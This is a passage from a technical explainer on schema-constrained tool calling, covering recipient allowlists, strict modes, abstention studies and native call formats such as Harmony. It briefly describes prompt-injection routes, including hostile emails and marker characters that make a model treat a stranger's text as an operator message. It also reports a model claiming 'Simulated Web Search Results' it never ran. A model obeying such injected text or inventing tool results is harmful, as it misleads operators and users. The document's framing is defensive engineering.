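A filter can then contain other filters, nested to any depth. Each opening bracket needs a closing bracket, so the engine must track how many are open.

A finite-state machine cannot match opening and closing brackets at every nesting depth. Suppose a machine with 50 states reads anything from 0 to 50 opening brackets. That gives 51 cases, so at least two different depths must leave the machine in the same state. It then accepts the same number of closing brackets after both, which is wrong for at least one of them. A machine with more states has the same problem at a greater depth.

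A context-free grammar consists of rules like the three above, in which a symbol can appear in its own definition. The program that applies such a grammar keeps a list called a stack, adding an entry when a bracket opens and removing the latest entry when that bracket closes. The stack can grow as long as necessary, and its latest entry shows which closing bracket is due. OpenAI chose grammars over finite-state machines for this reason and gave the example of a web page whose elements contain other elements.

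Only recursive schemas require this. If the company limited filters to three levels of nesting, a programmer could write out each level separately and a finite-state machine would be enough, though the machine would grow with each level.

### A list of recipients as a permission

A schema can limit values as well as types. JSON Schema has a keyword, `enum`, that lists every value a field may take. The company could replace the plain `to` field with this one and turn on strict mode:

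```json
"to": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["dana@corp.example",
           "lee@corp.example",
           "priya@corp.example",
           "none"]
}
```

After the model writes the opening quotation mark of this field, the mask allows only tokens that begin or continue one of the four values. Even if a hostile message in the mailbox raised the probability of eve@other.example to 99%, the sampler could not produce it. In this field, at least, the operator can enforce the restriction requested in the system prompt.

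The fourth value, "none", is there because a list of only the three staff addresses can force the model to choose a wrong one. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to write to the outside auditor, who is also called Dana. Before the call begins, the model can still reply that it has no way to do so. But once it starts a call to `send_mail` with only the staff addresses available, it has to select one, most likely that of the Dana in the finance department, who would then receive a message meant for the auditor. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values if the input doesn't fit it, and recommends telling the model what to return in such cases. With "none" in the list, the model can return a valid value without choosing an address, and the dispatcher can treat that value as an instruction to send nothing.

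OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 listed values in a schema. If one list has more than 250, their combined length may not exceed 15,000 characters, which leaves room for about 880 addresses as long as Dana's. A larger company could use a pattern instead, a regular expression that the value has to match. OpenAI added patterns on 20 May 2025. This one admits any address at the company:

```
^[a-z.]+@corp\.example$
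```

The dollar sign at the end matters because Anthropic's API, for example, also accepts patterns that match only part of a value. Without it, the pattern would admit dana@corp.example.attacker.example, which belongs to somebody else. Even with it, the pattern permits addresses that don't exist, so the model can still make one up.

A scaffold can build a new list for each task and include only the people in the current conversation. This gives tighter control than a list of all staff, but every new list is a new schema, which the provider has to process before the first token and then stores for a while. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* introduced the company's equivalent of strict mode in its November 2025 version, and according to the current edition, the API keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use. Schemas lack the protections that Anthropic gives to health data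 in prompts, so Anthropic tells customers to keep such data out of lists and patterns. OpenAI likewise excludes schemas from its zero-retention option. A clinic that writes to its patients would do better to list code numbers and have the scaffold look up the addresses.

An operator also has to make sure enforcement is on. If a developer leaves out the `strict` setting, OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, tries to convert the schema to a form that strict mode accepts. If it can't, it falls back to ordinary function calling, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. The older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off by default. Without strict mode, the recipient list is only a strong hint. Setting `"strict": true` explicitly is safer, because the API then rejects an incompatible schema with an error.

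Even then, the limit depends on the provider's software, so the company would do well to keep its address check in the dispatcher too.

### What a schema cannot express

A schema describes the arguments of a single call. It can limit `to` to three people and require `body` to be a string, but it cannot determine which of the three the employee meant or check whether the March budget was really 48,000 euros.

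A schema also cannot enforce conditions that depend on anything outside the call, because each call is checked against it separately. The company might want the assistant to send a figure only after reading the message it came from, to send at most ten messages a day, or to send nothing until the employee has approved the text. Each of these conditions requires a record of earlier events, which the dispatcher can keep.

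Schemas can express some links between fields. With the keyword `anyOf`, the company could define one type of message that goes to anyone on the staff and has a plain body, and another that goes only to the finance department and may include an attachment. The operator has to write out every combination, so this is practical only for a few cases.

How much a schema restricts the model also depends on how narrowly the tool's author defines its fields. One of OpenAI's 2023 examples, `sql_query`, takes a database query as a single string. Strict mode can guarantee that the argument is a string, but the string could still contain a query that deletes every customer record. OpenAI's 2024 example is much tighter because it splits the query into a table, columns, conditions and a sort order, with lists of permitted values for the first two. The model can use it to look up late orders but not to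 write a deletion.

A developer's forum post, *Function calls consistently produce garbage in parameters*, shows that a correctly formed call can still contain a very bad value. The developer's agent called a function named `read_file` with the expected fields, including a string for the path. But the string began with a file name and continued with fragments of the model's reasoning, including a remark that the path was wrong because of the braces. The developer saw such calls at least 30% of the time. A check on types alone would have passed them all, because the path was still a string.

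### The documented exceptions

OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed several cases in which strict mode does not deliver a correct call. Most of them still apply.

A model can refuse a request for safety reasons, and a refusal overrides the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field so that the scaffold can detect it. Anthropic marks it with the stop reason "refusal", but the web request still reports success. A scaffold that checks only whether the web request succeeded would then look for arguments that may be missing.

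Some schemas can cause a model to refuse. In 2024, OpenAI suggested putting a field for the model's reasoning before the field for its answer, which could improve the answer. Anthropic now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead Claude to refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Operators still design the fields, but the provider has narrowed what they may ask for.

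The output can also end too early, usually because it has reached the token limit. Up to that point every token was valid, so the result is the beginning of a correct call:

```
{"to": "dana@corp.example", "body": "The March bud
```

A standard JSON parser would reject this. Some developers use software that repairs broken JSON by adding the missing quotation marks and braces, and a scaffold that used it would send Dana half a sentence. The scaffold can prevent this by checking why generation stopped, which both APIs report.

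OpenAI has largely removed only one of the exceptions to strict mode, the one for parallel calls. In 2024, strict mode did not work when a model made several calls in a single response, so developers who needed the guarantee had to turn parallel calls off. Since 20 May 2025, strict mode has covered parallel calls on OpenAI's standard models, but the API still disables it for parallel calls on models that a customer has fine-tuned. An operator that relies on a recipient list and uses its own fine-tuned model should therefore keep parallel calls off, because the API will not enforce the list when the model makes several calls at once.

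OpenAI's warning about wrong values also still applies. Its current guide suggests giving clearer instructions, adding examples, or splitting a task into simpler parts, but none of these guarantees a correct value.

Anthropic documents one more exception. Claude may return a value from a list with different capitalisation, typically in the first letter of a word after a space, and the API reports no error. For example, "Conversation topic 3" may become "Conversation Topic 3". Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values and to avoid lists in which two entries differ only in case. This rarely matters for email addresses, but if "Finance Team" and "Finance team" are different groups, a message could go to the wrong one.

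### Strict tools at Anthropic

Anthropic introduced strict tool use in November 2025, 15 months after OpenAI, as a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It now covers all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without strict mode, Claude might write "two" or put the digit in quotation marks, and the booking code would fail. Strict mode also guarantees that the tool's name is one of those provided, so a scaffold no longer needs anything like LangChain's stand-in for tools that don't exist.

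The two companies use the same basic method, but they accept different schemas:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive schemas | accepted | rejected |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | enforced, except on fine-tuned models | rejected |
| Patterns for strings | enforced, except on fine-tuned models | simple patterns only |
| Optional fields | required, but may be empty (`null`) | up to 24 per request |
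| Size | 5,000 fields and 1,000 listed values per schema | 20 strict tools per request |

These differences affect which limits an operator can enforce through the schema. Suppose a shop's agent may issue refunds of up to 100 euros. With OpenAI, the operator can write `"maximum": 100` in the schema, and the API will enforce it. Anthropic's API rejects that schema. When a developer wants a structured reply, Anthropic's software library can convert such a schema by moving the limit into the field's description. The limit then serves only as advice to Claude, though some of the library's functions check the result afterwards. For small whole numbers, the operator can instead list every permitted value, as Anthropic's flight-search example does with 1 to 10.

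The restrictions exist because building the grammar takes computation. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles the size of part of the grammar, since the output may or may not include that field. Ten optional fields allow 1,024 combinations. Compilation times out after 180 seconds. Anthropic recommends saving strict mode for tools where an invalid call would cause real problems. In the mail assistant, `send_mail` would get strict mode before `search_mail`.

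The API rejects strict mode for the versions dated August 2026 of Anthropic's own tool sets for operating a computer and a web browser. An agent can do a great deal of damage with either tool set, so the operator depends on other checks.

### Grammars for text that isn't JSON

OpenAI introduced custom tools alongside GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. These tools take a plain string instead of a JSON object, which suits code and commands because they are hard to read in JSON, where every quotation mark and line break needs an escape character. As with the text actions of 2022, the model writes its input as free text, but the API now marks where that text begins and ends, so the operator doesn't need a parser to find it.

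The operator can also supply a grammar for the string. It may be a regular expression or a set of rules in Lark, a notation for context-free grammars. For the mail assistant's search tool, this expression permits an optional sender followed by a phrase in quotation marks:

```
^(from:[a-z]{1,20} )?"[^"\n]{1,60}"$
```

The query `from:dana "March budget"` matches it. LangChain's old parser would have removed the closing quotation mark, whereas here the model cannot finish the string without one. A company could similarly restrict a command-line tool so that the model could only write commands that list or read files in one folder.

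A grammar gives the operator finer control over the form of a call than JSON Schema does, but is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's system first cuts the text into pieces, taking the longest piece that fits each time, and then applies the larger rules. If a rule asks for "any text, then a full stop, then any text", the first piece may match the whole text, including the full stop. OpenAI recommends matching such a passage with a single expression, setting a maximum length for each part, and keeping the grammar simple, since the API may reject a complex one.

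A grammar can also push the model into text unlike anything it learned to write. At each step, the mask removes the tokens the model would normally select, leaving the sampler to choose among unlikely ones. OpenAI says the typical symptoms are very long or repetitive output that obeys the grammar but has the wrong meaning. It suggests a tighter grammar, examples in the prompt, a description of the grammar in the tool's documentation, and more reasoning before the call.

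## What schema enforcement fixes and what it breaks

Enforcing a schema helps most when a model chooses a sensible action but writes it in a form that the program running its tools can't use. Small models often do this. One might call `find_email` when the tool is named `search_mail`, because names like `find_email` were more common in its training data. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, tried to prevent such errors by giving tools names that the model tends to produce. They compared this with constrained decoding, using a grammar that accepted only a JSON object whose tool field held an available tool name or a special value such as "None".

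The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. RoTBench, a benchmark with 105 test cases and 568 tools, measured whether a model chose the right tool. Part of another benchmark, MetaTool, measured whether a model declined to call a tool when none fitted the request.

| Model | Right tool (%), free | Right tool (%), constrained | Declines correctly (%), free | Declines correctly (%), constrained |
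|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 64.8 | 53.5 | 66.2 |

All four models chose the right tool more often under the constraint, and the two Qwen models gained most because the constraint removed their frequent format errors. The arguments improved much less. Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying the right parameters rose from 20.0% to 31.4%, far below its score for choosing tools. The grammar required the arguments to form an object but did not list the fields each tool accepts, so it could do little to prevent wrong or missing fields.

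Constrained decoding also helps diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Checking each position separately doesn't work for these models. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that takes its first character from ".1" and its second from "1." writes "..", which isn't. Dang and Ermon (2026) solved this in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* by sampling only from whole sequences that the constraint accepts. On BFCL-Live, a function-calling benchmark, their method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model took its most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. It added less than 5% to the running time.

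Qwen2.5-3B was the exception to these gains. It became 22.7 points worse at declining to call a tool. Lee, Song and colleagues suspect that a list of tool names makes a model more likely to name one even when none is appropriate. Renaming the tools raised the score to 74.5%, still below the 83.6% it reached without constraints.

### Calling no tool

Abstention means calling no tool when none applies. If an employee asks the mail assistant for tomorrow's weather, calling any of its three tools is a mistake, and calling `send_mail` could be embarrassing.

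Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, examined why enforcement affects abstention. A grammar limits which tokens the model may write, and it also determines where the output ends. A comparison of free and constrained output changes both at once, so Lee added a third condition and gave the model exactly the same prompt in all three:

- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **Short:** generation stopped at the first line break.
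- **Constrained:** generation stopped at the first line break, and the model could write only one of ten tool names or "None".

The test used 200 pairs of items from MetaTool. Both items in a pair contained the same request, but one offered ten tools including the right one, and the other offered ten unsuitable tools. Lee ran Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on requests in English and Korean, with five random seeds, for a total of 36,000 requests.

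The full effect of the constraint is the sum of two differences:

constrained − free = (short − free) + (constrained − short)

The first difference on the right is the effect of stopping early, and the second is the effect of the list. In percentage points of accuracy, the results were:

| Model and language | Abstention: early stop | Abstention: list | Abstention: both | Tool choice: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
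| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The worst case was the smallest model in English, where correct abstentions fell from 65.0% to 35.5% even though "None" was always on the list. For the same model in Korean, the early stop lowered the result by 20.0 points and the list raised it by 19.5. Someone who compared only free and constrained output would have seen a half-point drop and concluded that enforcement did nothing.

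Lee then examined the 698 cases in which the model failed to abstain in the short condition but abstained in the constrained one. In 545 of them, the short output had contained no readable answer. The scoring rule had not rejected a correct refusal in any of the 698. Lee concludes that the list makes output readable without improving the model's judgement. That fits most of the cases, but the other 153 short outputs were readable and wrong, so the list did improve some decisions. Compared with free output, though, the list made the two smaller models name a tool more often overall when none applied.

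In English, the 4B model gained 59.6 points in tool choice, but 53.7 of them came from stopping the output early. When it wrote freely, it often named several tools, which the scoring rule counted as an error. An operator could get most of this gain without a grammar by using a stop sequence, as the ReAct scaffolds of 2022 did.

These results apply most directly to a router, a model that only writes a tool name from a list. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's strict modes, a model can normally still answer in prose. Lee also sent the prompts as raw text rather than in the chat format these models were trained on. In a side test with that format, far fewer outputs were unreadable and the two larger models abstained more accurately, so a deployed router would probably produce different figures.

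### Response schemas that block tool calls

Operators also put schemas on an agent's final reply so that another program can read it. The company might want the mail assistant to return every answer as an object with one field for the answer and another for the message it came from. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) found that such a schema can stop an agent from calling tools at all.

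They noticed the problem in an agent their company was running, then tested it in three settings: tools without a response schema, tools with one, and the schema without tools. The task was to analyse an inquiry from an American importer of lighting. In the system prompt, they instructed the model to search the web for the buyer and look up industry standards before answering.

| Model | Runs with a tool call: tools only | Runs with a tool call: tools and schema | Valid replies: schema only |
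|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SGLang | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on vLLM | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% | 100% |

To find the cause, Li and colleagues followed a request through SGLang, an open-source program for running models. SGLang turns the response schema into a grammar and applies it from the first token of the reply. A JSON object has to start with an opening brace, but Qwen models write a tool call inside a tag that starts with an angle bracket. The first character of any call therefore has a probability of zero, and the model has to open a JSON object instead. After that, an angle bracket can appear only inside a string, where the scaffold would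 treat a tag as part of the answer's text and not run it.

This explains why none of the model-side changes tested raised the call rate. It stayed at zero when the prompt demanded a search, when the API setting `tool_choice` required a call, and after fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples. Training can raise the probability that the model assigns to a tool call, but the mask then sets that probability to zero. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than twenty.

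The agent reported no error, and the model still had to output the required fields. GPT-OSS-20B tended to leave them empty. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled the field for the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", though it had not run a search. Other outputs set `need_search` to true and ended there. In the mail assistant, the same behavior could produce a valid object with an invented budget and a reference to a message the assistant never opened, which would be harder to detect than an empty field.

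The main comparison used only one prompt and five runs per setting. A model that makes calls 45% of the time would still make none in five runs about one time in twenty. The evidence for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is stronger because more than 200 further queries also produced no calls, and the grammar explains why. The cause is less certain for GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super. The same grammar would block any call that doesn't start with a brace, but Li and colleagues traced only Qwen's format. They also could not inspect OpenAI's software to see why GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected.

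Their fix uses two passes. In the first, the model has its tools but no response schema, and the scaffold collects the tool results. In the second, the scaffold sends those results back to the model with the schema on and the tools removed. The tool-call rate rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and all replies still matched the schema. The fix requires at least one more request to the model, with all the tool results as input.

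A grammar that accepts either a tool call or a JSON reply could do this in a single pass. XGrammar, the engine that SGLang used here, can already combine free text with constrained calls. But operators have to know about the problem to ask for such a grammar, and they have little reason to look for it when the agent always returns valid JSON.

### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Researchers also disagree about whether structured output makes models reason worse. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy fell when models had to answer in a fixed format. According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), most researchers who followed up this finding tried to improve the decoder. Park and colleagues argued in 2024 that masking one token at a time distorts the model's preferences among valid outputs.

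The mail assistant shows how this can happen. Suppose an employee asks it to write to Dana, the outside auditor, and a recipient list allows only dana@corp.example, who works in finance, and "none". For simplicity, treat "dana", "none" and each domain as a single token. The model's probabilities for the complete value might be these:

| Value | Model's probability | After masking token by token | After excluding invalid values as a whole |
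|---|---|---|---|
| dana@audit.example | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| dana@corp.example | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The first token is "dana" with probability 0.88 + 0.02 = 0.90, and the mask allows it because one permitted address begins that way. After the @ sign, the mask blocks the auditor's domain, so the model has to finish with the company's. The message therefore goes to Dana in the finance department nine times out of ten, although the model gave "none" five times the probability of her address.

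Park and colleagues' method aims for the last column instead. It keeps the model's original probability *p*(*x*) for each complete valid output *x* and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1:

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*y*), where the sum runs over all valid outputs *y*.

With two allowed values, this is simple arithmetic. A grammar for a whole reply allows too many outputs to add up, so practical methods approximate the sum by sampling. The company could reduce the risk in the mail assistant by adding a yes/no field, placed before the address field, to record whether the intended recipient is on the list. The model would then make that choice before it could start writing "dana".

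Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from the decoder. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt and an enforced grammar. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Out of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect was present before enforcement, so even a perfect decoder would recover only a small part of the loss.

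Models probably lose accuracy when they write in a format because they work less thoroughly. About 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median difference over all answers was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made them much shorter or much longer. The formats for the mathematics test already had a reasoning field, so adding one is not enough alone to prevent the loss.

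Letting the model reason before formatting its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer in a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in two. When it reasoned first and then gave a structured answer in the same request, accuracy improved in 43 and worsened in 11. The second method saves a request but is riskier, particularly for the logic puzzles.

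Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did about as well or better when the prompt asked for a format, and enforcing JSON did not seriously hurt their performance. But GPT-5.4 nano had trouble with other enforced grammars. An enforced XML grammar cut its accuracy on the mathematics test by 59 points, and the model wrote placeholders for a solution instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this drop. The likely explanation is that OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON, which is a good reason to test any custom grammar before relying on it.

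Enforcement lowered scores only slightly in this study, but that result does not carry over to tool calls, which Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick explicitly exclude from their conclusions. Unlike an XML grammar, which changes how a model writes an answer, a list of tools determines which answers it can give. Lee's abstention study tested tool calls and found that the list alone lowered scores by up to 24 points.

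### Valid calls with wrong values

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested whether schema enforcement affects the values inside a call. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar events with a title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every output matched the schema even when the prompt merely asked for JSON, but enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct outputs from 91.5% to 48.0%. For a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model wrote the right date, time, attendee and topic but gave a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

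Of the 104 wrong events under enforcement, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error, which makes a general loss of ability unlikely. A mask that removed only schema-breaking tokens is also an unlikely cause, because the model already wrote valid events every time without it, so the mask would have changed almost nothing. Either the grammar was stricter than the schema, for example about spacing or field order, or some other difference between the two set-ups affected the model. An operator who sees such a drop should compare the two raw outputs character by character before attributing it to the model.

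Ray also ran a broader test with three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short tasks such as arithmetic and tracking objects. Each method produced 3,000 outputs:

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Contains the right answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Matches the schema and is right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Matches the schema and is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

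The third row matters most to a program that reads the output, and it hardly changed. These models did badly on the tasks with or without enforcement. Without enforcement, a validator would have rejected 38.5% of the outputs, and the scaffold could have tried again or asked a person. With enforcement, it would have rejected none, even though nearly nine in ten outputs were wrong.

Ray calls the loss a constraint tax and defines it as

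tax = max(0, accuracy without the constraint − accuracy with it).

This formula counts any gain in accuracy as zero. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, answered more accurately with enforcement, but its tax is listed as 0. Averaging these taxes over many models would make enforcement look worse than it is, so an operator measuring its own agent should record gains as negative taxes.

### Testing an agent before turning enforcement on

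Some of these findings apply to large models and some may not. A grammar that rules out the start of a tool call does so for any model, and Li and colleagues saw it happen at 397 billion parameters, though whether it happens depends on the software that runs the model. It is less clear whether the losses in abstention extend to large models. In English, the loss shrank from 29.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 8.8 at 4 billion, which suggests that larger models lose less, but those models all belong to one family. Lee, Song and colleagues applied their constraint only to models of up to 8 billion parameters. Tests of recent closed models gave reassuring results for reasoning in JSON but didn't measure abstention, so operators who use large hosted models have to measure it themselves.

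The test should start with the tool list. Wherever the model must choose from a list of tools, the list needs a "no tool" value, like the "none" in the recipient list. Without it, a constrained model cannot abstain, so any measurement of abstention is meaningless.

The company can then build pairs of requests from its own records, as in MetaTool. The request "Find Priya's message about the forecast" would appear once with `search_mail` available and once without it. In the second version, the assistant should call neither `read_mail` nor `send_mail`. The company should score the two versions separately, because an average can hide a serious loss. Across the six combinations in Lee's study, abstention fell by 14.7 points on average, yet the combined score rose by 7.7 points because tool choice improved. With 200 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, which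 is precise enough to detect the large losses that Lee found in the smaller models. If the model writes only a tool name, the company should also run it with the stop rule but no list, to see which of the two causes any change.

The company should run the same requests with the response schema off and on, and count the runs that contain at least one tool call. The count has to come from the raw output or the dispatcher's log, since a final reply can describe a search that never took place. A drop from 100% to zero will show within a few runs, but detecting a drop from 95% to 85% reliably would take about 140 runs in each setting. If calls disappear, the two-pass arrangement is the simplest fix.

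Finally, the company needs requests with known answers so that it can check the recipient, figure and date in each call. Ray recommends reporting valid but wrong outputs separately from invalid ones. For the mail assistant, the count of valid but wrong outputs would include every well-formed message sent to the wrong Dana. The company should repeat this count whenever the model, schema or serving software changes.

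## Working with a call format trained into the model

A schema restricts what a model can write in a call. Without one, the form of the call depends mostly on the model's native format, the layout the provider trained it to use. Hosted APIs hide this format from the operator. It matters more to operators who run an open-weights model themselves, and to anyone whose tools differ from the ones the model was trained on.

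### How a format enters the weights

A provider starts by adding reserved tokens to the model's vocabulary, each with a fixed meaning, such as the start of a message or the end of a call. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its two open-weights models. The company took GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and added tokens for a new format called Harmony.

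The provider also writes a chat template, the rule that turns messages and tool descriptions into the sequence of tokens the model reads. Most templates write the whole conversation out as text, which the tokenizer then converts into tokens. If a stranger sends the mail assistant an email containing the characters of a marker, and the software does not encode the email separately, the tokenizer can turn those characters into the real marker. The model would then read the rest of the email as a new message, perhaps one from the operator. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 replaces the usual text template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from the vLLM project, which develops open-source software for running models. This makes it easier to keep markers separate from text that other people wrote.

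Next comes fine-tuning on example conversations in the new format. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

*L* = −Σ log P(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum usually runs only over the tokens *s*ₜ that the model should write itself. A call counts towards the sum, but the tool's result does not, because the model should read results and never write them. After enough examples, the format's own markers become by far the most probable way to begin a call.

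The last step is reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each run a score *R*, and training makes the better runs more probable. In the simplest version, each run changes the weights in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) · ∇ log P(run),

where *b* is the average score and ∇ log P(run) is the direction that makes the run more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss to reason and to use a web browser, a Python interpreter and functions that developers define. The score in such training often depends only on the outcome of the task. A badly formed call then lowers the score only if it makes the task fail, so a program that quietly repairs bad calls during training also removes the penalty for writing them.

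### One call in two formats

In the mail example, the assistant's first step is to search for "March budget". Alibaba's Qwen3 models write this call in a layout often called the Hermes format, after an earlier family of open models. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, print the template. It lists the tools in the system message as JSON, followed by an instruction to put each call between two tool_call tags. With the tags described in words, the model writes:

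```
(opening tool_call tag)
{"name": "search_mail", "arguments": {"query": "March budget"}}
(closing tool_call tag)
```

In Qwen3, the tag that opens a tool call is a single token. When the model is not set to reason first, the first token of its reply therefore determines whether it calls a tool or answers in prose.

Harmony describes tools in a notation borrowed from the programming language TypeScript:

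```
namespace functions {

// Find messages that match a query.
type search_mail = (_: {
query: string,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

A reply in Harmony can contain several messages, each on one of three channels. The analysis channel holds the model's reasoning, the commentary channel holds calls to the developer's functions, and the final channel holds the answer for the user. The same search looks like this, with line breaks added:

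```
(channel marker) analysis
(message marker) I need the final March figure first. (end marker)

(start marker) assistant
(channel marker) commentary to=functions.search_mail
(constrain marker) json
(message marker) {"query": "March budget"} (call marker)
```

Qwen3's format includes the tool's name in the JSON, but Harmony puts it in a header before the JSON. Harmony's constrain marker gives the type of the arguments, so the software that runs the model can switch on a JSON grammar at that point. In the examples in Volcengine's *ChatML vs Harmony*, the Qwen-style layout puts a tool's result between tool_response tags, whereas Harmony returns it in a message from the function to the assistant. After writing to Dana, the assistant would tell the employee that it had done so on Harmony's final channel.

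Other model families use different formats. In *grammar parser maintenance contract*, Rémi Louf writes one search call in three formats. DeepSeek's puts the arguments in a marked block of JSON, while GLM-5's uses tags instead, with one pair around each argument's name and another around its value.

### The parser moved into the serving software

Software still has to turn these tokens into the structured object that an API returns. Operators used to write the parser for this, but it is now part of the serving software, the program that runs the model. In the documentation for its Harmony library, OpenAI (2025) tells developers that they need not worry about the format if they use gpt-oss through an API or a program such as vLLM, because that software handles it. An operator who serves an open model still has to select the right parser. vLLM's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a guide to running that model,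 lists a setting that names the model's own parser and says that tool calling requires this setting.

Louf explains that these parsers keep breaking because each team has to work out a new model's format separately. Every serving program needs a parser for every model family, and the engines that enforce grammars need the same information to find where a call begins. With Google's Gemma 4, for example, vLLM removed the markers around the model's reasoning before the text reached the parser. Louf proposes a shared description of each format that all of these programs could read. He heads dottxt, a company that works on structured generation, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the bug reports he cites are public.

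One fault with gpt-oss closely resembles the failures of 2023. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer describes an agent that searches a user manual. The agent could handle questions that needed a couple of searches, but when a question needed about five or more, it would at some point return a raw Harmony call as text. LangChain treated this text as the final answer and ended the run. In the mail assistant, the employee would see a line of markers and a search query, and Dana would get no message.

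The developer traced the fault to the model writing the call on the analysis channel, where gpt-oss puts calls to its built-in tools. The software did not handle calls to a developer's own functions there. The developer fixed this with a regular expression that looks for a function name and the text between two markers, much like LangChain's parser for ReAct, and the fix has a similar weakness. The pattern searches any reply that contains no ordinary call, so if a stranger's email includes text in Harmony's layout and the model quotes it to the employee, the fix would turn the quotation into a call.

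Participants in the thread disagreed about whether the model or LangChain was at fault. The model used the wrong channel, and LangChain had no rule for that case, so fixing either one could have worked. One participant gave up on function calling, described the tools in the prompt and asked for a structured reply instead.

A second fault affects the tool's name. The smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes writes a channel marker directly after the name, where a space and the constrain marker should be. The parser then reads the name, the marker and the word "commentary" as one name, which matches no tool. The developer eous (2026), in *[Bugfix] Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser*, proposed removing everything from the marker onward, and reported that failures fell from about 35% to zero. The proposal doesn't describe the test, so 35% may not be typical. Another developer regularly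 saw the fault in long tasks with the smaller model, often only after ten or more turns, but not regularly with the larger one.

Whether the calls worked depended on which part of vLLM an operator used. They worked in one of its streaming interfaces because the code there recorded the name before the stray marker arrived. The same output produced a failed call in three other places. Two operators running identical weights could therefore have reported very different reliability.

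Chat templates also contained errors. In a thread on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, developers compared the template for gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's guide. The template left out the constrain marker when it wrote the model's earlier calls back into the conversation, so the history the model read differed slightly from its own output. An OpenAI employee explained that developers who build messages by hand have to set this marker themselves, and confirmed a separate mistake in the guide. The model's settings also left the call marker out of the list of tokens that end generation, so the model kept writing after its call.

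Updates can introduce new faults. *Parallel Tool Calling not working in latest commit* reports that gpt-oss-120b returned only one of two weather requests with a newer version of its files, although its reasoning had called for both. With the August version, it had returned both. In *tool_choice*, the forum user paolovic reports that GLM-5.2 on vLLM returned an error or hung indefinitely when the request required a tool call, but worked when the call was optional.

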